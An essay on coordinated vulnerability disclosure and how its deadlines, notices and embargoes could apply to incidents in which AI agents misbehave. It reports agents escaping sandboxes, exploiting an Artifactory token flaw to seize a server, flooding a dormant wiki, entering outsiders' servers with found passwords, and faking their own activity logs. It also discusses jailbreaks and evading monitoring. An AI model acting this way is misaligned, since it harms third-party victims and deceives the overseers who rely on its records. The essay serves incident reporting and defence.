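A coordinator is most useful when many companies' products share a flaw. If one company releases its fix early, attackers can study it and attack the other companies' customers. The companies therefore agree on an embargo, a period during which they all keep the flaw secret. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the system that translates website names into network addresses. With CERT/CC's help, dozens of companies secretly prepared fixes and released them on the same day, 8 July. Kaminsky had asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for a month, but the details leaked after 13 days.

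Google Project Zero (2019) argues against embargoes that include many parties because they raise the risk of leaks, slow down fixes, and cause disputes over who deserves to be told. Some flaws still need a long embargo. The team allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. It had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of making it, naming the affected product and the date the deadline expires. Project Zero made the change to help companies that build other firms' components into their own products (Willis, 2025). These companies often don't know that a fix is coming, so their users wait longer for it. The announcements contain no technical details that would help an attacker find the flaw.

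### Why software makers cooperate

A software maker can't keep a reported flaw secret on its own, because the finder can publish it. In the earlier formula, a disclosure deadline raises the probability of discovery to almost 100% on a date the maker knows in advance. The maker can influence only whether a fix is available when its customers learn of the flaw.

Somebody else may find the same flaw. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for about two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company separately found it within days of each other in 2014. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put the rate at 15% to 20% for the software it covered. At these rates, outsiders would find between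 one and five of every 100 secret flaws during a 90-day deadline.

AI models may increase the rate at which separate parties find the same vulnerability. On 9 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke out of its sandbox into the machine that ran it, and a second agent independently did the same later that night. Both ran on the same model, so they probably searched in similar ways, as would anyone who used that model to attack the same software.

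Customers also expect software to have flaws and judge a company partly by how it handles them. Willis hoped the industry now agreed that the existence of flaws was "neither surprising nor alarming". A software company can advertise how quickly it fixes them, as JFrog's managers did in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), published three weeks after OpenAI's report. Few AI developers could yet present an incident with a runaway agent to customers this way.

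The finder's threat to publish has to be credible, and Google's Project Zero makes its threat more credible by applying its rules to Google too. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists every report and its deadline. On 3 November 2026, it showed six overdue flaws, five of them in Google's Pixel and Android products. The oldest had missed their deadline by more than four months.

### How the custom developed

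In the early 1990s, CERT/CC and software makers usually kept flaws secret until there was a fix, and some makers never produced one. Frustrated researchers began to publish full details, often with working attack code, on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. They argued that criminals already knew about many of the flaws and that only embarrassment made companies act. Makers replied that the researchers were arming criminals. In 2001, after several damaging computer worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft called full publication "information anarchy".

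Compromises had already begun to appear. In 2000 a researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave a software maker five working days to reply before he felt free to publish the vulnerability. CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule the same year. Many companies called this approach "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. Microsoft switched to the term "coordinated disclosure" in 2010.

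Google's researchers spent more than a decade letting software makers decide when vulnerabilities would be disclosed. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so Google's Project Zero team adopted a fixed disclosure deadline. The team uses "coordinated disclosure" to mean the older practice of letting the maker decide, but most people now also use the term for policies with deadlines.

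Some organizations sued researchers to stop them from disclosing vulnerabilities. In 2005 Cisco sued Michael Lynn after he demonstrated an attack on its routers at the Black Hat conference, where workers had already torn his slides out of the printed handbook. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained an order stopping three students from presenting weaknesses in its fare cards. A judge lifted the order ten days later, but by then the authority had made the students' confidential report public by including it in its court filings.

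Because of lawsuits like these, researchers began to publish anonymously or not tell the maker at all. Companies that wanted to hear about flaws therefore began promising not to sue anyone who looked for them in good faith and followed published rules. The US Defense Department made such a promise in 2016, and in 2020 the cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to do the same. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law.

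A promise not to sue binds only the organisation that makes it, so a researcher who accesses another company's data can still face legal action. Even so, these promises removed much of the personal risk of reporting, and companies gave up little by making them because suing researchers had rarely kept a flaw secret.

### Whether publication speeds up fixes

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to measure how software makers respond when a flaw is made public. Once a flaw was public, a maker that had not yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment as it was while the flaw was secret. For example, if a maker has a 1% chance each day of fixing a secret flaw, the fix takes 100 days on average. Publication would raise the daily chance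 to about 2.5% and cut the average to about 40 days.

Software makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were quicker than commercial companies. Because the published flaws were not chosen at random, the study would overstate the effect if researchers tended to publish flaws that were easier to fix, though a second set of data gave similar results.

Project Zero's record also suggests that deadlines work. From February 2015 to July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, for a total of 97%. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that the team listed as resolved in early November, half had taken 42 days or less. The team acknowledges that certain makers deal with its reports before those that have no deadline, so some of this speed may come from delaying other researchers' reports.

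Publication also helps attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, studied attacks on decoy computers. When a software maker released a fix for a previously secret flaw, attacks on that flaw jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw, then easily attack customers who haven't installed it.

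JFrog's customers faced this danger in August 2026. The company fixed a critical flaw in Artifactory, its package server, on 28 August. By 2 September, CISA had added the flaw to its list of those attackers were known to be using, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

JFrog disclosed less that autumn. Its *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* announced on 26 October that an update fixed several severe flaws, but withheld their identifiers to protect customers who had not yet upgraded. Project Zero would probably object that secrecy mainly hurts customers, because skilled attackers can work out a flaw by comparing the old and new software, while most customers lack the time. That argument is strongest against long delays. Withholding details for a few weeks can still help if customers use the time to upgrade, but they have less reason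 to hurry when they don't know what the update fixes.

### Policies for flaws that models find

AI developers now find many flaws in other people's software because their models are good at it. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced a policy for reporting these flaws, and OpenAI issued a version of it that September. Under the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer checks each flaw that an automated system finds before OpenAI reports it privately to the software's maker.

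OpenAI sets no deadline. It usually publishes only with the maker's consent, but it may publish without consent if, for example, there is credible evidence that someone is exploiting the flaw, the maker does not respond or act, or the law requires publication. The company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which might take makers longer to fix.

Anthropic chose a deadline closer to Google's. It gives software makers 90 days to fix flaws that Claude finds, and normally waits up to 45 days after a fix before publishing the full details. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its unpublished findings. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the flaws, but once Anthropic releases the findings, anyone can check that they were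 written by April and haven't changed since.

Any deadline is harder to meet when there are many flaws to fix. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project might handle one report in 90 days but not fifty. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, notes that some types of flaw are too widespread to report to each maintainer by hand, and plans to distribute fixes for them automatically.

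OpenAI's open-ended approach spares such volunteers, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping quiet about a flaw because it is hard to fix or because the software's maker is an important supplier or customer. Google's experience before Project Zero also suggests that many makers will use all the time they are given. A deadline with rare, published exceptions seems better, since it allows for hard cases and still lets outsiders see when a maker is late.

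### The flaw OpenAI reported to JFrog

OpenAI's policy covers flaws it discovers while using other companies' software, so the policy applied when agents attacked the Artifactory server. The server renewed an access token even when the agents had forged its signature, and it returned a valid token with administrator rights. Willison's timeline of the company's August talk puts OpenAI's report to JFrog on 4 July, but OpenAI's later technical report dates it to 6 July, which fits better because responders found the takeover on 5 July.

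Neither company has publicly matched OpenAI's report to a CVE number. The closest match is CVE-2026-65616, which JFrog describes as a failure to properly check refresh token signatures, allowing ordinary users to obtain an administrator's token. The dates below assume this is the same flaw.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents exploit the flaw | – |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports it to JFrog | 0 |
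| 15 July | JFrog releases a fix | 9 |
| 22 July | JFrog reserves a CVE number | 16 |
| 27 July | JFrog publishes the CVE record | 21 |

JFrog's nine-day fix was fast by the standards of Project Zero's list. If OpenAI had applied Google's seven-day deadline for exploited flaws, the fix would have arrived within the three-day grace period. JFrog had good reasons to hurry even without a deadline, because a large customer had reported a serious flaw that an AI agent had already exploited.

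JFrog reserved the CVE number a week after the fix and the day after OpenAI's first public post about the Hugging Face attack. Its release notes for 15 July now include the number, so JFrog must have added it later. The publicity may have led JFrog to issue the formal notice sooner, but JFrog could equally have planned to wait while customers upgraded.

JFrog wrote that OpenAI had reported the flaws "immediately" and was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. OpenAI's security team reported the token flaw within about a day of finding the takeover, but another team had seen agents online in late May, about six weeks earlier. Agents were exploiting new flaws within days, so "fully patched" can only have meant protected against the flaws the two companies knew about.

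One of these let agents replace a trusted file in the server's store with their own. OpenAI identifies it as CVE-2026-66384, and JFrog fixed and published it on 12 August. Another, which let agents run commands on the server, closely matches CVE-2026-65617, one of nine flaws that JFrog fixed on 27 July. OpenAI has not published when it reported either flaw, so outsiders can't calculate how long the repairs took.

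The public records contain very little about the agents. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026) includes an assessment from 27 July that lists exploitation of the token flaw as "none", although agents had been exploiting what appears to be the same flaw a month earlier. JFrog's security notice that day didn't mention exploitation either, though its blog post did. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921*, the record for another flaw in the July update, credits an OpenAI employee as the finder and doesn't state whether a model was involved.

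These omissions matter little for repairing Artifactory, since customers need the same update whoever found the flaw. They matter more to other AI developers, whose own agents might also attack a package server when a task seems impossible. OpenAI knew whom to tell about the software flaw, but it had no similar custom to follow in deciding whom to warn about the agents' behaviour. Other developers first learned how the agents had taken over the server from the Black Hat talk on 5 August, 30 days after JFrog received OpenAI's report.

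## Applying vulnerability disclosure rules to model behaviour

JFrog could fix the flaws in its package server but not the agents' tendency to attack it, which was a fault in OpenAI's product.

Coordinated disclosure relies on a finder who can publish if the maker delays. When an AI agent breaks into someone's system, the developer is usually both the finder and the maker, so nobody outside is pressing it to publish. This affects how well each part of software disclosure practice applies to model behaviour.

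### Notifying a stranger

Of the vulnerability disclosure rules, private notice applies best to model behaviour, and it is more urgent there than for software. A product flaw may never hurt anyone, but after an AI agent breaks into a system, its transcript may already contain the victim's passwords or data. The victim needs to know which account the agent used, when and from which network addresses, and which files it opened.

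The difficulty is reaching the victim. JFrog has a security team that expects reports, but an agent's victim may be a small firm that has never dealt with the developer. An email from a stranger saying that an AI has broken into the firm's server also looks like a scam, so the developer should give the firm a way to verify the email, such as a case number to quote when calling the developer's public switchboard.

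Some victims may have nobody the developer can notify. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the dormant German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A go-between can help in such cases. Before publishing its account of its July incident, UK AISI told GitHub what the agents had done there, and GitHub helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. A hosting company or a national cybersecurity agency could do the same for a victim that doesn't answer.

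OpenAI allows itself to publish a software flaw without the maker's consent if it can't reach the maker. That exception needs changing for intrusions. Publishing a flaw lets the product's users protect themselves, but naming a company whose server is still vulnerable mainly helps attackers. A developer that can't reach a victim should publish the event without identifying the victim, and keep trying to reach it.

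### A deadline that no outsider holds

No outside researcher could have set Anthropic a 90-day disclosure deadline for the January intrusion that the company found in August, because nobody outside the company is known to have connected the intrusion with Claude. The only possible deadline for an incident like that is one the developer sets for itself.

OpenAI adopted such rules in September 2026. Under the framework described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a suspected case for safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, go on a slower track, although OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Employees who disagree with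 a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

The slower track therefore covers the cases in which outsiders have the most at stake. Developers can reasonably take longer to publish an account, but the victim shouldn't have to wait for publication to be told. A short deadline also achieves little if nobody flags the case. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI published with the framework happened the previous October, about eleven months before publication.

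For some incidents, an outsider could enforce the disclosure deadline. AISI told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions and published the next day. A commercial evaluator such as Irregular would lose clients if it did the same, but developers could agree on a standard contract clause for all evaluators. The clause might let an evaluator publish a two-line notice naming the client if the client had published nothing within 30 days of learning about an incident. In the earlier formula, this would raise the probability of discovery to nearly 100% for incidents in outside tests, but it would not affect incidents in a developer's own training runs.

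### Fixing a tendency

A developer can check a software patch with a clear test, such as whether it rejects a forged token. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, explain that machine-learning models lack a clear line between exploited and unexploited states. To fix a flaw, a developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose, and a flaw that is gone from one version can return in the next. Cattell et al. propose keeping the evidence from each accepted report and testing later versions against it.

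That testing takes many runs when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model attacks real systems in 1 in 10,000 simulations, the upper limit of Irregular's estimate, and its developer retrains it and then runs 10,000 simulations without an attack. Even if the retraining had changed nothing, the chance of this result would be about 37%. The developer would need about 30,000 runs without an attack to reduce that chance to 5%.

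Replaying a known incident from just before the model's decision takes far fewer runs. In Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, the model went ahead about 45% of the time, so a hundred replays would be enough to detect a drop to 20%. But a model might improve in the replayed situation and still misbehave in others, so a developer should also test variations.

Companies disagree about whether disclosure deadlines are suitable for AI. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Blocking may help less with agent incidents, because many happened in cyber evaluations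 that developers ran with the protective filters off.

Google's point is a good reason not to make publication depend on a complete fix. A developer should publish once it has closed the route the model used to get out and the victim has changed its passwords. Both can happen within days. A developer that waited until it had trained the behaviour away might never publish.

### Warning competitors

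A flaw in Artifactory affects only companies that use Artifactory, but rival developers' models can share a tendency to misbehave. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35. Although the rates differed, a warning about either model would have given the other company a reason to check its own.

A coordinator like CERT/CC would be as useful for shared model behaviour as it is for shared software flaws, but the embargo could be much shorter. A developer can respond to a warning the same day by checking its sandbox's internet access and searching its transcripts. A long embargo would mainly protect the first developer's reputation, since a criminal gains little from hearing that AI agents try passwords they find online.

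Developers don't seem to warn each other about flaws routinely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report, but the survey found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum could share incidents with each other through the forum's existing channel. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the channel covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and model autonomy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the channel, which would show whether it works without revealing what they tell each other.

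### Identifiers and credit

A CVE number identifies a flaw in particular versions of a product. A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and network access, so it is harder to decide whether two incidents involve the same flaw. Cattell and colleagues propose a similar numbering system called Common Flaws and Exposures. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes that a neutral body issue such numbers once a reporter and the developer have established that a safety hazard is real.

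Agent incidents probably need two ID numbers, one for each event and one for a shared cause. Readers could then see that the intrusions in Irregular's tests came from a single faulty scenario and still count every victim. Somebody would have to define the shared causes first, but the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed use incompatible categories, and their forms range from 7 to 53 fields.

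The practice of crediting whoever finds a flaw is easy to apply to model behaviour when the finder is an outsider. Wiedermann-Moeller, who traced OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face in May, deserves the same recognition as someone who finds a flaw in a router. But outsiders often have to choose between credit and access. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic both require confidentiality agreements in their bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and neither lets participants publish without consent. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

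It would be odd to give a developer credit for finding damage its own model did. A public record could instead state who found the incident and how, for example through the developer's own search, an evaluator's alert or the victim's logs. Customers and regulators could then decide how much weight to give the developer's honesty.

### Proposals for disclosing AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues designed a process for users to report a model that does something it shouldn't. The user submits examples of the inputs and outputs. The developer first checks that the examples support the claim, then compares the behaviour with the model card, a public document that would have to describe the model's purpose and limits in detail. If the developer rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data.

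The panel would stop a developer from being the only judge of its own model. But an agent incident may involve an unreleased model with no public card, as happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic in July. The authors also worry about reports built on unrepresentative examples, since all models make mistakes. This concern matters less for intrusions, because the authors accept that some events are serious enough to count as flaws even if they happen only once.

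A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to fill in a different form for each company. With FLARE-AI, the researcher fills in six required fields, and the same report can go to developers, security agencies and public databases. FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm, following a 2025 paper by Longpre and co-authors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations when it opened in July 2026.

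Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would grade each report on a common scale, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, set a limited embargo, and pay the finder from a fund supported by developers. It would also publish how long each developer took to fix its models. Anthropic has adopted part of this approach in a programme for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5. Participants sign no confidentiality agreement, may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers.

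These proposals mostly help people outside the company. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat drafted another proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), with incidents like those of July in mind. They wrote it for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on 4 August, three weeks after Hugging Face had been a victim of such an incident.

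Under the draft, members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A developer would therefore have to report such an event even if its model had treated the target as simulated. The rule also avoids the difficult judgement about deception that California's law requires.

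| Proposal | Main requirement | Adoption by early December 2026 | Covers incidents the developer finds itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated flaw disclosure (Cattell and colleagues) | Detailed model cards and an appeals panel | A 2024 pilot at the DEF CON security conference | No, an outside user starts the process |
| Numbered safety hazards (*Building Trust*) | A neutral body that issues the numbers | None apparent | Not its purpose |
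| FLARE-AI (Longpre and colleagues) | None, since use is voluntary | Demo open since July | Possible, but the form is for outside reporters |
| Jailbreak clearinghouse (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) | A common severity scale and limited embargoes | Some features in Anthropic's programme | No |
| SAFE (Linux Foundation) | Confidential report in four business days | Draft, with no final version apparent | Yes |
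| OpenAI's framework (Fried and Sabin) | Publication in 6 or 12 business days for simpler cases | OpenAI only | Yes |

SAFE is the only one of these that would bind several companies to report what they find in their own records. But Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, two of the companies with the most to report, belonged to the alliance. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but that is less encouraging without those two companies.

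### A timetable for an invented incident

Suppose a developer is training an agent to do purchasing work, and the agent needs a parts list that its instructions left out. It finds a password in a public code repository, logs in to the file server of a parts supplier that has no relationship with the developer, and copies the list along with 300 customers' addresses. A monitor flags the login at 10:00 on Monday morning. An engineer reads the transcript and stops the run by noon.

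The deadlines below run from the alert, so the developer gains no extra time by leaving alerts unread. If the developer had instead found the login months later in old records, the deadlines would run from that discovery, and each report would have to give the dates of both the login and the discovery.

| Step | Latest time | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the supplier | 24 hours | The password to change, login times, network addresses and files copied |
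| Notice to other developers | 3 days | What the agent did, its tools and instructions, and how it got online |
| Short public statement | 7 days | What happened and when, how many outsiders it affected, and what is still unknown |
| Full report | 45 days | Complete timeline, staff decisions, tests of the cause, and changes made |
| Correction | 2 days after confirming an error, plus a scheduled update on day 90 | The error, the new facts and the latest test results |

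The developer should notify the supplier first, because the password is still public and anyone could use it. The transcript records the login and the files, so the developer already has the facts the supplier needs. In July, Anthropic took three days, from a Friday to a Monday, to notify its victims. A 24-hour limit would have meant working on Saturday, which seems fair when someone else's server is exposed. The supplier may also face Europe's 72-hour deadline for telling a regulator about the addresses, and would need most of that time for its own checks.

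Other developers should hear about the incident by Thursday. Waiting until then gives the supplier time to change the password, though the warning wouldn't name the supplier anyway. This three-day deadline is only slightly stricter than the four business days SAFE would allow for a confidential report. If the agent had been in a shared evaluator's test, the evaluator's other clients should hear within 24 hours, because the same open route might be exposing more victims.

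The developer can wait up to a week to publish a statement. Recent practice shows this is feasible, since Anthropic published six days after identifying its first intrusions and AISI published seven days after its alert. The statement could be this short: "On Monday one of our models, while in training, used a password it found online to enter another company's server. It copied files that included customers' addresses. We have stopped the run and told the company. We do not yet know why the model did this." If the affected company needs longer to secure its server, the developer may delay publication once, by up to seven days, and must disclose the delay afterwards.

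**The full report** takes longer because someone has to interview staff, search other runs and test explanations. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after it connected its agents with Hugging Face, and Anthropic published its revised assessment 47 days after it identified the first intrusions. Forty-five days is therefore demanding but realistic. AISI published its own analysis on 23 October, 87 days after the alert, so 45 days won't always be enough to explain the model's behaviour. If the explanation isn't ready, the developer should publish everything else on time, including when staff first noticed a problem and what they decided to do.

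Corrections need their own deadline. Suppose that on day 20 the developer finds that the agent had also logged in nine days before the alert and copied a second folder. The developer should tell the supplier that day and correct the public statement within two days. The correction should be dated and leave the original wording visible. Anthropic added a dated correction to its July post on 3 August, after getting the name of an OpenAI evaluation wrong.

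The day-90 update matches SAFE's deadline for reporting on repairs, and developers should publish it even if they have nothing to correct. If every developer does this after every incident, readers won't take an update as an admission of error. The update can also show whether the behaviour has returned. Suppose the agent used the password in 40% of replays before retraining and 6% afterwards. The full report should call that a reduction. If a newer model uses the password in 15% of replays by day 90, the update will show that the improvement didn't fully last.

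### What to leave unpublished

The developer should not name the supplier unless the supplier agrees or has already named itself, as Hugging Face did. Leaving out the name may not be enough to hide its identity. For example, publishing the name of the fictional target in Opus 4.7's test would have pointed to the real company with almost the same name. The developer should ask the victim to check a draft for such clues, but the victim should have no say over how the report describes the developer's conduct.

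The developer should also withhold:

- passwords, access tokens and the places where the agent found them, even after the victim has changed them, because people reuse passwords
- personal data that the agent read or copied
- flaws that the victim or a software maker has not yet fixed
- working attack code, and any sequence of commands that would work against other targets
- the names of junior staff, though not the decisions they took

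Transcripts are the hardest case because they contain all of this along with the best evidence of what the model did. In July, Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI run and withheld the others to protect the victims. That was a reasonable compromise as long as an independent reviewer could read the rest, which Anthropic later arranged with METR.

A developer that withholds records from the public should still keep them. SAFE's draft would require members to keep the prompts, the agent's commands and its permissions. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the harness, the software that runs an agent and passes on its commands, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison holds only if the developer can't edit the recording. Some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, so the records should be stored where neither the model nor the team that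 ran it can change them.

The developer should still publish the dates, the number of victims, the model's name, whether customers were already using it, how it got online, and how many records the developer searched. None of this information helps an attacker, and other developers need it to judge whether they have the same problem.

### Objections

**Published reports could help attackers.** A detailed account of how 700 agents coordinated would interest criminals as well as safety researchers. Developers can remove most of that risk by withholding attack code and details of unfixed flaws, because the remaining techniques are usually familiar. Anthropic's models, for example, got in through weak passwords and similar basic faults. The risk is harder to remove when the useful details are about the model itself. Other developers want to know which instructions and conditions lead a model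 to carry out an attack, but a criminal with a similar model could copy them. A coordinator could share those details only with developers, but nobody has shown that a dozen competing companies can keep them secret.

Early reports contain mistakes, such as Anthropic's July claims about what its models had believed. A seven-day statement avoids that kind of mistake if it covers only what the model did. If a developer must discuss causes, it can follow *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, which suggests describing behaviour as consistent with an attempt to evade monitoring while stating that nobody has established intent. The essay also asks that officials' summaries of the report keep this uncertainty. Developers can't stop journalists from dropping the caveats, which is a reason to write cautiously but not to publish late.

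**Trivial reports could make serious ones harder to spot.** In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses, and that overly broad mandatory rules could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The timetable would apply only when a model enters or misuses someone else's system. Anthropic's wider search found only four serious cases of that kind, a number any agency could handle. Developers could report everything else as quarterly totals.

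It is still unclear which incidents developers should have to report. The Next Web pointed out that the wiki incident fits none of the categories in the EU's code of practice, because it caused no obvious security breach or serious harm. A rule about misusing other people's systems would cover the 17,000 unwanted posts in that incident. Read literally, it might also cover an agent that ignores a website's terms of use while looking up a train time, which could happen thousands of times a day. Nobody has yet proposed a way for staff to distinguish the two cases without legal advice.

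**Nobody can enforce the deadlines.** Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that OpenAI had acted voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that legislators should expand existing laws.

Some partial remedies don't need a new law. Evaluators could control the deadlines for the tests they run. A developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its confidential report on day 3, as Anthropic did for unpublished software flaws. When the full report appeared, outsiders could check that the developer hadn't rewritten the confidential one. They could also count the fingerprints more than 45 days old that still had no published report.

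A fingerprint can expose a developer that delays a report, but not one that never writes a report. If an incident happens in a developer's own training run and the victim notices nothing, outsiders can't tell a missed deadline from a month without incidents. Software researchers don't face this problem, because anyone with a copy of the product can look for the flaw. Only a leak, an auditor with access to the transcripts or a legal duty backed by inspections could reveal the missed deadline.
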